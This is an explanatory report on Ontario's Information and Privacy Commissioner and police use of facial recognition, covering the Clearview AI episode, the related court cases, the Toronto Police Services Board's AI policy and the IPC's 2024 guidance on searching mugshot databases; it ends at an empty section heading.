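# Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner on police facial recognition and AI

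## Ontario's privacy regulator and police use of Clearview AI, 2019 to 2021

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) is the province's independent regulator of privacy and access to information. The title refers to both the Commissioner and the office the Commissioner heads. The IPC oversees how Ontario's public bodies, including the police, handle personal information. In early 2020, several Ontario police forces admitted that their officers had been using Clearview AI, an American facial recognition service built on billions of photographs copied from the web. Later arguments in the province about police use of facial recognition and artificial intelligence are hard to understand without this episode.

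### The regulator, the boards and the chiefs

Two statutes define the IPC's jurisdiction. The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) covers provincial bodies, including the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP), and its municipal counterpart, MFIPPA, covers city and regional forces. Both give people a right to request government records and limit what personal information an institution may collect, use and disclose.

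The IPC can issue orders on some matters but can only use persuasion on others. If a police force refuses to release records, the requester can appeal, and an IPC adjudicator can order the force to hand them over. The Commissioner can also order an institution to stop collecting personal information in breach of the statute and to destroy what it has collected. In 2020, however, the IPC could only ask police forces to notify it before they adopted a new tool. Brian Beamish, then Commissioner, told Global News that Ontario's privacy laws did not require organisations to contact his office about new programmes, though he strongly encouraged it. The IPC's guidance documents are also only advice, and do not bind even its own tribunal when it decides a complaint.

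A civilian police services board sets policy for a municipal force, and a chief runs the force day to day. In Toronto, the board is the Toronto Police Services Board (the Board) and the force is the Toronto Police Service (the Service). The Solicitor General, a provincial minister, oversees the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP). The Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC) is separate from these bodies. It can hold a force to the privacy statutes, but it does not write police policy or command officers. When the Clearview story broke, the chiefs told officers to stop using the software.

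### How a facial recognition search works

A facial recognition search has four steps. The software first finds a face in the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that police submit. It then measures features such as the width of the nose and the distance between the eyes, and turns the measurements into a faceprint, a numerical template of the face. Next, it compares that faceprint with another and computes a similarity score. After repeating the comparison across a whole database, it returns the candidates whose scores reach a set threshold. *Facial Recognition and Mugshot Databases* (2024), guidance for police from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes the technology in similar terms.

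The search returns a list of people who look alike, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a candidate who scores above the threshold but is somebody else. A false negative occurs when the right person is in the database but the search doesn't return them. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million comparisons between different people wrongly scores as a match. A search of 1.5 million photographs would then return one or two wrong candidates on average, while a search of three billion at the same threshold would return about three thousand. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but might drop the person police are looking for.

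In late 2019, Toronto officers were searching databases of roughly those two sizes. The smaller one was the Toronto Police Service's own collection of about 1.5 million arrest photographs. Police take such photographs under the federal Identification of Criminals Act, which lets them photograph and fingerprint people charged with more serious offences. According to the Service's *Clearview AI* (2020), an internal review dated 27 March of that year, the Service studied the privacy effects of searching these photographs in 2017 and bought a system from NEC in March 2018 for $451,718. Only six FBI-trained staff could use it. By May 2019 officers had run 2,591 searches. By the Service's figures, about 60% produced a possible match and about 80% of those matches led to the identification of an offender, so a little under half of all searches ended in an identification. The Chief reported on the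 system to the Board that month. Beamish told Global News that his office had found no compliance problem, based on the information it had received.

Clearview's database held over three billion images, according to the law firm DWW. The company had taken them from social media and other sites without asking permission, and people could be in it without ever having been charged with a crime. An officer uploaded a probe image and got back a ranked series of pictures, each with a link to its source. The company told customers that results were "indicative and not definitive" and that police had to confirm them by other means. Its staff would not testify in court about how the system worked.

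### Clearview AI in Ontario's police forces

Clearview AI reached Toronto police through child exploitation work. In October 2019 a detective constable attended a victim identification task force in the Netherlands, where the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated the tool, and she tried it there on active Toronto cases. A free trial followed within days of her return. She told the Service's Intelligence section about it on 29 October, and on 11 December she presented it to an internal case conference of about 100 people. The number of accounts then rose sharply. The Service never bought a licence or signed an agreement with the company.

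Nobody senior had authorised the use of Clearview. Supervisors received material from the company including pricing options and a "legal verification", but the company's published claim of independent verification concerned US law. Detectives did not meet Crown attorneys, Ontario's public prosecutors, until 30 January 2020, after *The New York Times* had exposed how Clearview built its database. Command officers learned of the tool on 4 February. Chief Mark Saunders learned of it on 5 February and ordered everyone to stop using it that day. The Service had told Global News in January that it did not use Clearview, but confirmed to the outlet on 13 February that it had.

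The Toronto Police Service then surveyed its users. Of the 145 accounts on Clearview's list, one was a duplicate and 29 had never run a search. The remaining 115 officers had run 2,827 searches in about three and a half months. Sex Crimes had the most users (35), followed by Homicide (26) and Intelligence Services (14). Fifty-one officers used the tool in 84 criminal investigations, and the other 64 uploaded images only for testing or training. About 54% of all searches had an investigative purpose. Nine officers kept using the tool after 5 February, but the Service accepted that they had not known of the order. On 6 March the Chief's office prohibited any artificial intelligence that the Board and the Service had not already approved.

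By the Service's count, Clearview advanced 25 of the 84 investigations. CBC News, in *Toronto police used Clearview AI facial recognition software in 84 investigations*, counted four suspects, 12 victims and two witnesses identified or located. Finding a dozen victims, most of them sexually abused children, is a serious benefit and explains why the detectives were keen. But the 25 successes are poor evidence of accuracy, because the count relies on what users told their own force and doesn't show how often the tool identified the wrong person.

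Toronto was the best documented of several Ontario police forces that used or tested Clearview AI. The OPP at first declined to say whose software it used. CTV News reported in *OPP admit to using controversial facial recognition software Clearview AI* that officers in four specialised units had been on a free trial since December 2019. They had used it mainly to identify victims, and in one case the work led to a charge. The OPP ordered them to stop once it found out. MobileSyrup reported that Durham, Peel and Halton police had confirmed to the press that they had used the tool. Global News listed Hamilton among the forces that had admitted using or testing it, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP, citing CBC News, added Waterloo. Most of these forces have no public count of searches comparable to Toronto's.

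London's police went through the same reversal as Toronto's. Their chief stated in February 2020 that the force did not use Clearview. The *Toronto Star* then wrote to the force that it had data suggesting employees had used it, and the force opened an internal investigation. These accounts suggest that free trials let individual officers adopt the tool before their commanders knew it existed, so a chief who denied its use may have been misinformed.

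Beamish had told Global News in January that he would be "very concerned" if Ontario police were using such a service. In a public statement in February, he said his office had known nothing of Toronto's use until the Service contacted it on 5 February, although the office had made clear in the past that police should consult it before using this type of technology. He questioned "whether there are any circumstances where it would be acceptable" to use Clearview. The Toronto Chief had already halted the searches, and Beamish asked any other forces using Clearview to stop immediately and contact him. He said his staff would approach the forces named in the press, and he promised to re-examine Toronto's use of facial recognition more generally. An IPC lawyer met the Service's lawyers and detectives on 21 February.

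Years later, the office used its power to issue orders in disputes over access to police records. When someone asked the London police for their facial recognition records, the force withheld many emails as employment matters because they belonged to a misconduct investigation. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order MO-4664* (2025), the adjudicator rejected that argument because the emails were about using the software in police work. She ordered the force to make a new decision on those records and to release others, but let it withhold some that would reveal investigative techniques. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Order MO-4641* (2025), the adjudicator dismissed an appeal over records of the Peel police's Clearview trial, finding that the force had released what it should.

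### The investigation of the company and the court cases

On 21 February 2020, the day of the Toronto meeting, four regulators opened a joint investigation of Clearview itself. *Commissioners Launch Joint Investigation into Clearview AI* (2020), from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, named them as the privacy authorities of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Many Ontario police forces were involved with Clearview, but the IPC was not part of the investigation because Ontario, unlike the other three provinces, has no privacy statute for private companies. Patricia Kosseim, who succeeded Beamish in 2020, told members of Parliament about this gap in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022). The IPC could pursue the police who used Clearview's tool, but the company's dealings with Ontarians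 fell to the federal commissioner because federal law covers most businesses in the province.

The four commissioners published their findings on 3 February 2021 under the heading *Clearview AI's Unlawful Practices Represented Mass Surveillance of Canadians, Commissioners Say*. They found that Clearview had breached privacy law in two ways, by collecting people's images without consent and by doing so for a purpose that no reasonable person would find appropriate. A release from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia compared the result to putting millions of people who would never be implicated in a crime "continually in a police lineup".

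Clearview argued that the photographs were publicly available and so exempt from the consent rule, and it went to court in all three provinces. It lost in British Columbia in December 2024 and lost its appeal on 18 February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), a unanimous Court of Appeal decision written by Justice Iyer. The exemption covers sources such as newspapers, books and magazines, and the judges accepted the commissioner's view that social media is different. The lower court had pointed out that people can change or take down what they post there. According to the law firm Carters in *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026), the order requires Clearview to stop offering certain facial recognition services in the province, and to make best efforts to stop collecting residents' facial data and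 delete what it collected without consent. Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for leave to appeal in April 2026, and the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed the application still undecided in early June.

Alberta's result was more mixed. In 2025 the Court of King's Bench found the commissioner's reading of the exemption reasonable, but held that the exemption, read that way, violated freedom of expression. The judge reasoned that scraping by a bot is not expressive in itself but can be when it feeds a service that conveys meaning to customers, and that such a broad consent rule would also catch ordinary search engines. DWW recounts that he therefore struck the words "magazines, books and newspapers" from the regulation, so that the exemption could cover other material that people have intentionally made public.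 He still accepted the finding that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable and upheld the order. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a running case record, listed an appeal for 9 October 2026. In Quebec no court had ruled on the merits by May 2026.

The Alberta reasoning is the most important part for police because, if higher courts follow it, the lack of consent will become a weaker objection to scraped photographs, and Clearview's purpose in collecting them will matter more. So far, every court to rule on the merits has decided the question of purpose against Clearview.

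### May police use what a supplier collected unlawfully?

In June 2021, the federal privacy commissioner at the time, Daniel Therrien, found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, had used Clearview's tool unlawfully because Clearview had gathered and used the pictures illegally. His finding, in a special report to Parliament, went further than a ruling against Clearview, which would not automatically mean that its police customers had broken the law. Therrien later told the House of Commons committee that the RCMP had done nothing to check whether Clearview's collection was legal and had no system for making sure that it deployed new technology lawfully.

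The RCMP disagreed, arguing that nothing in section 4 of the federal Privacy Act obliges it to verify how a private supplier obtained its data. The section allows a government institution to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the institution's programmes or activities, and identifying abused children plainly relates to policing. Therrien did not accept the RCMP's argument, and in May 2022 he repeated his finding to the committee. Section 4 does not mention suppliers, but under the RCMP's reading, police could obtain from a vendor a database that the vendor had no right to compile, and the privacy law binding the vendor would not protect anyone from the search. Therrien asked Parliament for a clearer statute.

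Section 4 does not govern Ontario's municipal and provincial forces, but the IPC has stated a rule for them. Its 2024 guidance says police are "generally not permitted" to collect, retain or use personal information that another police force, a public institution or a commercial supplier collected or compiled unlawfully. The IPC cited Therrien's report and two of its own decisions, MO-2225 under the municipal statute and PO-2826 under the provincial one. Those decisions give the rule a basis in Ontario law, so it need not depend on the outcome of the dispute over the federal Act. However, the guidance is not binding, and the word "generally" allows exceptions that it does not specify.

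FIPPA and MFIPPA allow police to collect personal information for legitimate law enforcement purposes. Under the guidance, police also need independent authority from another statute or the common law when people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information.

By March 2020, two Toronto cases before the courts relied at least partly on evidence that officers had generated with Clearview. Eric Neubauer, a Toronto defence lawyer, told CBC News that such investigations could be challenged under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects against unreasonable search, though he had not yet seen a Canadian court examine the tool's use. The Toronto Police Service said it had no plans to use Clearview again, and in February 2022 the Toronto Police Services Board included a ban on illegally sourced data in its new policy on artificial intelligence.

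## The regulator's advice on Toronto's police AI policy, 2021 to 2022

In November 2021 the Toronto Police Services Board published a draft policy on artificial intelligence and asked the public to comment. No Ontario statute fully governed police use of AI, and the Board believed that no other police board in Canada had written such a policy. More than 40 people and organisations replied, including Clearview AI. Commissioner Patricia Kosseim sent the IPC's reply, with 15 recommendations, on 20 December. The Board adopted the policy on 28 February 2022.

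The new rules bound the Chief under the Police Services Act of the time, whereas the IPC's letter was only advice.

### The draft and its five risk tiers

The Toronto Police Services Board's draft policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, required the Chief to set up a procedure for rating every new AI technology, and the rating determined the next steps. Officers could not use a new technology before getting approval. A tool the Service already had also counted as new if the Service gave it a new purpose or substantially different data.

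| Tier | What the draft placed in it | What the rating triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Tools with no human in the loop; indiscriminate covert mass surveillance; data from an illegal or unknown source | The Service could not adopt the tool |
| High | Tools that link biometrics to personal information, such as facial recognition; data of poor or unknown quality; systems that nobody can fully explain | A report to the Board, Board approval, at least 12 months of tracking, a second report within 15 months, and public consultation after deployment |
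| Moderate | Tools whose bias or errors a human reviewer may struggle to notice; tools that suggest how to allocate resources | The same as for high risk, without the public consultation |
| Low | Other tools that help officers make decisions about members of the public | Notice to the Board, with reasons for the rating |
| Minimal | Everything else | No report to the Board |

The Chief had to assess a tool before seeking money for it, signing an agreement or acquiring it, even at no cost. The Service would also list its high-, moderate- and low-risk tools on a public website.

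The Toronto Police Services Board's consultation page, *Use of New Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy*, gave an example for each risk tier. It rated software that recommends where to send units to suppress crime as high risk, and software that recommends where to send officers for traffic as moderate. But the draft policy listed any process that "suggests an allocation of resources" as moderate, so rating the first tool higher would have required some other ground, such as biased data.

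### What the IPC recommended

In her letter, Kosseim (2021), in *The Toronto Police Services Board's Public Consultation*, called the core idea of stricter safeguards for riskier uses "a reasonable conceptual foundation". Her staff had already commented on an earlier draft that June. Six of her recommendations were about definitions and scope:

- a short, plain definition of AI;
- a definition of bias that looks at outcomes;
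- a section on scope that expressly covers free trials by individual officers;
- express coverage of de-identified information and information about groups;
- a clear duty to assess AI already in use;
- risk ratings based on harm, which take account of context and which affected communities help to design.

Four recommendations dealt with oversight. The Commissioner asked for an anonymous whistleblower channel to the Board, clear roles and enough expertise for risk assessments, record-keeping rules, and fuller public disclosure. Two more set out requirements for human review and for explainability, meaning how far people can understand why a system produced a result. The last three asked the Board and the Service to keep consulting the public and the IPC, and to establish when public consultation should come before deployment.

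#### Rating risk by harm

Kosseim objected that the draft gave examples of its risk tiers without defining them, and that the examples were of different kinds. Some described a harm, others a flaw in the data, a gap in oversight or a particular application. That makes it hard to compare two products intended for the same job. Two facial recognition systems, for example, would both be high risk because they link biometrics to personal information, even if one returned far more false positives. It is equally hard to tell whether a safeguard has reduced the risk.

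The Commissioner wanted the Toronto Police Service to ask what kind of harm a tool could do, how severe it would be and how likely. Her list of harms included discrimination, loss of autonomy, psychological harm and loss of trust in the justice system. Examples could show how the same kind of harm varies from tier to tier. She also wanted the Service to consider tools together, since several might create a risk that none poses alone.

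#### Defining bias by its outcome

The draft defined bias as consistently flawed output affected by flaws in a tool's design or training data. But data can be accurate and still come from an unfair situation. If police have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than another, their records may correctly show more arrests there, and software trained on those records will direct officers back to the same streets. It is unclear whether such data is "flawed". Under Kosseim's definition, output would be biased if it consistently misidentified certain people or put them at a disadvantage on illegitimate grounds. People could then object to a result without first proving its cause.

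#### Free trials, group data and tools already in use

The draft already covered tools acquired at no cost, so in principle it covered free trials. Kosseim was concerned that officers could mistakenly think a trial fell outside the policy, and she cited press reporting on Clearview. The draft applied only to technology that uses information about "members of the public", a phrase it did not define. Kosseim asked whether the phrase included suspects, victims, people in custody, job applicants and officers themselves.

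Her argument about group data went beyond privacy law's usual concern with information about identifiable people. A gunshot detector need not identify anyone, but its alerts send police to the neighbourhood where it is installed. More police there may find more crime, which may make the neighbourhood seem to need still more police. De-identified crime statistics can have the same effect when an AI system uses them.

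The draft required the Chief to stop using any existing AI tool rated extreme-risk and to report those rated high- or moderate-risk to the Board. But a tool has a rating only if someone assesses it, and the draft did not clearly require anyone to find and assess the AI the Service already used.

#### Human review and explainability

A human in the loop is a person who must confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it. Kosseim saw value in this safeguard but warned against relying on it. Reviewers may defer to software because they think it is more objective than their own judgement (automation bias), and they may share the biases that shaped the data. She argued that reviewers provide little protection unless they have the time, training and information to disagree with the machine. She asked the Service to log what reviewers do and report measures of their work to the Board. She thought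 it might be wrong to let AI make even the first recommendation when a decision depends heavily on discretion.

The draft policy treated the lack of a human reviewer as a harm in itself. The Commissioner preferred to treat human review as a mitigation that the Service adds to reduce a risk it has already identified. Similarly, she thought a good explanation should lower the assessed risk and the lack of one should raise it, with a minimum standard for every tier. Even a low-risk tool can make it harder for police to answer an access request if nobody can explain its output. The standard for an adequate explanation would depend on the use. For facial recognition, she pointed to draft guidance under which police would test a system's false positive and false negative rates, without having to explain fully how it matched a particular face.

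Her letter says the draft policy rated AI that is not fully explainable as an extreme risk, but the published draft lists it as high risk. She may have been working from an earlier version. Her main point applies to either rating, because she objected to letting a single feature determine the risk tier regardless of what the tool does.

#### Oversight from inside and outside

A whistleblower channel would let officers tell the Board about violations without going through their superiors. That could matter because, in the Clearview episode, many officers knew of the tool weeks before their commanders did.

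Kosseim agreed with the Law Commission of Ontario (2021), the province's law reform agency, that police should publish their assessments of AI tools. If confidentiality prevented that, the Service should at least publish a summary of the risks and the planned safeguards. She also wanted the Service to keep records that included a system's inputs, information about its training data, and what human reviewers saw and did.

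### What the Board changed

The Toronto Police Services Board amended its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022), in January 2024. The current text does not mark the changes, so some details below may date from the amendment. Lorinc, in *Trying to police the way cops use AI-based investigation tools*, counted 21 operational provisions shortly after adoption, and the current text has 22. The Board's 2022 summary confirms that it improved the risk categories, definitions, consultation rules and monitoring after hearing from the public.

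| Subject | Draft, November 2021 | Kosseim's advice | Adopted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Ban on "indiscriminate covert monitoring" | Overt surveillance also carries major risks | Ban on monitoring a population, openly or covertly, and on analysing indiscriminately collected data about one |
| AI already in use | Stop extreme-risk tools; report high- and moderate-risk ones | Expressly require the Service to assess existing tools | Identify and assess all existing AI by December 2024 |
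| Human in the loop | A human must evaluate the output | Give reviewers time, training and information | A "qualified" human, accountable for the decision; no rule on time |
| Bias | Defined by its cause | Define it by outcome | Still defined by its cause |
| Risk tiers | Lists of examples | Rate kind, severity and likelihood of harm | "Potential to cause harm", followed by lists of examples |
| Unexplainable AI | High risk | One factor among others, with a minimum standard for all tiers | High risk; no minimum standard for all tiers |
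| Free trials; de-identified data | Neither named | Name both | Neither named |
| Whistleblower channel | None | Anonymous and secure, to the Board | None |

The first three rows show movement toward the IPC's position, but other groups wanted similar changes. Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson (2021), in *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of New Artificial Intelligence*, made 33 recommendations with the support of LEAF, a women's legal charity, and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They too asked the Board to cover overt surveillance and existing AI. They also asked for limits on the mass analysis of data that police already hold, a request closer to the adopted wording than anything in the IPC's letter. The phrase about potential to cause harm also resembles their request that the Board rate tools by potential harm, without waiting for proof.

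The Toronto Police Service's own Equity, Inclusion & Human Rights Unit (2021) warned that human reviewers might approve AI output without scrutiny, and it proposed a risk matrix that separated the conditions behind a risk from its possible effects. It also suggested adding the words "directly or indirectly" to the definition of bias. The Board adopted that wording, and the policy now defines bias as output affected directly or indirectly by flaws in design, training data or a system's own learning. This definition lists more causes than the earlier one, but a critic must still identify a flaw because the Board left out the IPC's outcome test.

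The Board also made changes that the IPC had not requested. It doubled the monitoring period for high-risk tools to 24 months and now requires a review of their continued use every two years, instead of every five as in the draft. Thomasen and colleagues, the equity unit and an Ottawa consumer advocacy group, the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (2021), had all wanted reviews at least once a year. The Board moved tools that suggest how to allocate police resources from moderate to high risk, as the Centre had requested. The Centre had also proposed a high rating for tools that predict whether someone will offend, but the Board rated them extreme risk.

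The outside groups disagreed about unexplainable AI. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre wanted it banned, arguing that if a Chief cannot explain a system, the Board has no legitimate basis for approving it. According to the Centre, the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Consultation on the Toronto Police Services Board's Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2021) had also called for a ban. The argument is serious, but many modern systems cannot be fully explained, including some whose error rates police can measure. The Board kept the high rating, so police can still use such tools if the Board approves them.

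The IPC also made some progress on matters outside the table. The Board dropped a clause that had treated anything requiring a privacy impact assessment as AI, which both Kosseim and the equity unit had criticised as too broad. When the Chief seeks approval for a high- or moderate-risk tool, the report must now include the results of any privacy assessment and feedback from the IPC, the public and affected communities. The report then goes on the Service's website, except for anything the law allows the Board to keep confidential. This is fairly close to the disclosure Kosseim wanted, though the Public Interest Advocacy Centre had also pressed for it.

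Officers' concerns still go through the chain of command. After deploying a high- or moderate-risk tool, the Chief must tell the Board what concerns members of the Service have raised. That rule does not help an officer who wants to report a breach of the policy by the Chief.

### Two facial recognition searches under the adopted policy

If a company offered a Toronto detective a free trial of a tool like Clearview, the detective could not use it without approval and training, and the Service would have to assess it before acquiring it, even for free. Facial recognition would ordinarily make the tool high risk, but the policy assigns an extreme rating when the data used to train a system or produce its results is "known or thought to be illegally sourced", or when the source is unknown. The privacy commissioners' 2021 findings against Clearview meet that test, so the tool would be an extreme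 risk and the Chief could not adopt it. The policy gives the Board no power to make an exception.

Clearview has contested those findings in court, and a company with a similar product might persuade a judge that its scraping was legal. Even then, the ban would probably still apply, because the tool would analyse indiscriminately collected data about a large part of the population, which is a separate ground for an extreme rating.

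A new system for searching the Service's mugshot database would be high risk because it would link faces to personal information and police could use it to identify people for arrest or questioning. This is true even though the source of the photographs is known and federal law lets police take them. The Chief would therefore have to report to the Board before buying or using the system. The report would have to cover 16 matters, including the legal authority for collecting the information, evidence of accuracy, the vendor's record, possible effects on groups that human rights law protects, and a plan for auditing searches. The Board could approve the system, allow a pilot, ask for more analysis or seek an independent review.

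If the Board approves, the Chief tracks agreed indicators until 24 months after full deployment. A first report is due within 15 months and a second within 27, which leaves three months to write up each year of monitoring. The Board uses these reports, which must include the results of a public consultation, to decide whether the Service may continue using the AI. When a search may have contributed to a charge, police must tell the Crown about the AI's possible influence.

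Different rules apply to systems that the Service was already using when the Board adopted the policy, such as the mugshot system bought in 2018. Once the Service identifies such a system as high risk, the Chief must report it with a plan to pause its use within three months, study the harms and seek approval to continue.

### Kosseim's answer to Parliament

At the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 2 May 2022, MP Matthew Green asked Kosseim whether the final policy reflected her advice. She said her office's consultations with Toronto's police and their board tended to be "highly constructive". She added that her office had made recommendations, "not all of which were adopted", and was still being consulted on the procedures for carrying out the policy.

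Green asked what important advice the police had left out. Kosseim passed the question to Vance Lockton, her senior technology and policy adviser, who had compared the advice with the final text. He said that anything important that was missing could still be added in the procedures. He mentioned better definitions of the risk levels and a clearer account of how oversight would work, and thought it understandable that a high-level policy lacked them.

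Lockton's answer is persuasive for the risk ratings, since the policy requires the Chief to develop a detailed assessment tool that could measure severity and likelihood. It is less persuasive for the other gaps. The Board's policy defines bias, and the Chief's procedure can add to that definition but not replace it. A whistleblower channel set up under the Chief's rules would also depend on the office it is meant to bypass.

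Thomasen and colleagues had sought firmer limits than the IPC had, including a moratorium on police algorithms that fail tests of reliability, necessity and proportionality. *All-knowing robots are not inevitable, and other lessons on AI use* (2022), a UBC News article based on Thomasen's views, still listed the ability to ban uses such as mass surveillance among the things the Board got right. The Toronto Police Service then took over work on the details and published a draft AI procedure for public comment on 24 November 2022.

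## The guidance on facial recognition and mugshot databases, 2022 to January 2024

On 2 May 2022, the day Kosseim answered MPs' questions about Toronto's AI policy, she and Canada's 13 other privacy regulators published two documents on police facial recognition. In a joint statement, they asked legislators for a new law, and in joint guidance, they advised police on how to act under existing laws. In January 2024, the IPC published guidance specifically on using facial recognition to search mugshot databases.

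### The law the commissioners wanted

Canada has statutes on how police handle DNA samples, fingerprints and mugshots, but none written for facial recognition. The regulators listed four elements of such a law in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Recommended legal framework for police agencies’ use of facial recognition* (2022):

- a list of permitted purposes, limited to compelling ones such as serious crime, and a list of banned uses, including mass surveillance and the monitoring of peaceful protesters;
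- a requirement that every deployment be strictly necessary for a specific need, and proportionate;
- an independent body that police must notify, or ask for approval, before they start a programme, with powers to audit and make orders;
- privacy protections specific to the technology, such as accuracy testing, human review of matches and a ban on keeping images of people whom police have cleared.

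Therrien, as federal commissioner, told MPs that general principles were not enough, because a statute that only requires police to act proportionately lets them interpret "proportionately" in a way that suits their interests.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies* covers every police use of the technology, from live cameras to old photographs. The regulators had been consulting on a draft since June 2021 and received 29 written submissions. Most respondents found the draft helpful but too general to be much practical use, and Ontario police forces were among those who asked for advice on specific uses. The IPC chose to advise on mugshot searches, which some Ontario forces were already running. It spent 2022 consulting police, academics, ministries and civil society groups, as it reported in *Next-generation law enforcement*.

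### The call for a moratorium

Some groups wanted police to stop using the technology until a law was in place. Stevens and Solomun called for a federal moratorium in *Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, arguing that federal institutions were already using people's facial information without adequate direction from the Act. Privacy International and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) raised the more basic question of whether facial recognition has a role in policing at all in their joint reply to the draft guidance.

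Therrien told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that privacy commissioners have no power to impose a moratorium, so only legislation could bind police to one. He also opposed a complete ban in the meantime, because police can use the technology for compelling purposes such as finding missing children. He suggested that the RCMP commit to principles its representative had described a week earlier, under which any use would be targeted, limited in time and checked by trained experts. He called this a voluntary partial moratorium.

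His point about powers explains why the commissioners did not order a halt, but they could have asked Parliament for one, as they did for a statute. The real disagreement was over whether the benefits of continued use justified the risks until a statute was in place, which depends partly on how long that takes. When the IPC published its guidance 20 months later, it still found no clear or comprehensive rules on police facial recognition in effect in Ontario.

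### Do police have legal authority to make faceprints?

The 2024 guidance is not binding, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario states in it that it is not an endorsement of the technology. It applies to forces planning a programme and to those already running one. The IPC begins with doubts about whether police have the legal authority to run these searches. Its argument has five steps:

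1. Turning a mugshot into a faceprint generally means collecting new and sensitive biometric information, separate from the photograph. The IPC cites its own investigation of facial recognition in Ontario casinos and several findings by other Canadian commissioners.
2. When people reasonably expect privacy in the information, FIPPA and MFIPPA are not enough, and police need separate authority from another statute or the common law.
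3. Canadian courts have held that people keep a reduced, but still reasonable, expectation of privacy in their non-conviction records.
4. The Identification of Criminals Act authorises fingerprinting, palm printing and photography, and contains no reference to facial recognition. In *R. v. Beare* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Act does not "grant unlimited powers to use unrestricted methods to establish identity". Police may use only the processes that the federal cabinet has approved.
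5. Even if a court reads the Act as covering faceprints, it lets police take mugshots only of people charged with serious crimes, and keep them only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

Police can reasonably reply that they hold the photographs lawfully, that the Act exists to help them identify people, and that the software does faster what an officer could always do with an album. At least two Ontario forces planned to compare images under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian cops contract Idemia facial recognition*. The album comparison is limited, though, because no officer could leaf through a million photographs for every blurry camera still, whereas faceprints allow every search to include everyone in the collection. The IPC's third step, however, is narrower than its conclusion, because it concerns people who were never convicted and applies less strongly to someone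 convicted of robbery.

The joint guidance left the question open and told forces to get a legal opinion. It also described other possible sources of authority. At common law, police may interfere with someone's liberty while carrying out a duty if the interference is reasonably necessary, given the duty's importance and the extent of the intrusion. A judge can also issue a warrant under section 487.01 of the Criminal Code for a technique that no other statute covers. A warrant seems better suited to a single search than to a permanent database of faceprints.

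No court or tribunal had ruled on the lawfulness of these programmes when the 2024 guidance appeared. Kosseim had warned MPs in 2022 that Charter rulings might take several years. The closest case since then is *R. v. Kawall*, which the Ontario Court of Appeal scheduled for hearing on 17 March 2026. According to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *CCLA intervenes in Kawall on police use of intrusive facial recognition technologies*, police photographed Mr. Kawall in a parking lot without grounds to suspect him of anything. About three weeks later, a low-quality video captured an offence involving two suspects. Police eventually linked the photograph to the unidentified suspect, based on his height, hair and associates, and used facial recognition to identify the man in it.

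The trial judge found that the officer who took the photo had broken Ontario's rules on street checks, but that Kawall had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the photo. The CCLA argued on appeal that photographing someone now amounts to demanding their name, because police can find it later. Carolino (2026) reports in *Civil liberties group to intervene in Ontario Court of Appeal case* that the parties had not raised the constitutionality of facial recognition itself, and that the court accepted that the evidence could not support a broad ruling on it. The appeal was therefore about a photo taken in public, and was poorly suited to deciding whether police may make faceprints from mugshots.

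### The purge rule

The Identification of Criminals Act sets almost no time limits on keeping mugshots. Its only deletion rules cover certain offences that police deal with by ticket, including some under the Cannabis Act. For everything else, police services boards decide. The IPC recommends that forces purge three kinds of record from their mugshot databases:

- non-conviction records, where the charge ended in a dismissal, withdrawal, stay or acquittal;
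- records of summary offences, the least serious class, including hybrid offences once the Crown has chosen to prosecute them as summary ones;
- youth records, once the period in which the law allows access to them has expired.

A force should do this before it launches a programme and every year afterwards. The IPC gave forces with existing programmes until January 2025, one year after publication, to start. A force may delay a deletion if the record is tied to a linked case or an appeal. Any other exception should be rare and follow criteria in a written policy, and the force should document each decision for its annual audit.

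Parts of the rule restate what the IPC understands the law to be. An Ontario court held in *R. v. Fogah-Pierre* (2023) that police must routinely destroy expired youth records, or at least make them inaccessible to everyone, including officers. People whose charges ended without a conviction also have a common law right to ask for their mugshots to be expunged, and police must agree unless well-defined exceptional circumstances apply. An annual purge would also help people who don't know about that right or don't use it.

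The purge also matters for discrimination. If police have arrested Black or Indigenous residents more often without good cause, those residents will be overrepresented in the database and will appear more often as candidate matches. The joint guidance warns that such an imbalance can reinforce itself, as Kosseim had said of gunshot detectors. Purging non-conviction records would remove some of these people. It would also remove the people with the strongest Charter argument, so a force that purged thoroughly would have a better case that its programme is legal.

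In the consultation the regulators began in June 2021, some respondents, largely from law enforcement, cautioned against blanket protections for biometric data in police databases. The regulators also heard that deletion might destroy evidence that could clear someone. The exception for linked cases addresses this concern only where police already know of the link, but the possibility of an undiscovered link would justify keeping almost anything.

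The IPC's rule is stricter than the 2022 joint guidance on keeping images. The commissioners would have let police keep an image for a separate lawful purpose if the facial recognition system could not access it, whereas the IPC wants the record removed from the mugshot database altogether. The IPC's rule is looser on pardons, because its list omits removal after a pardon, which the joint guidance called for.

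### How serious is a "serious crime"?

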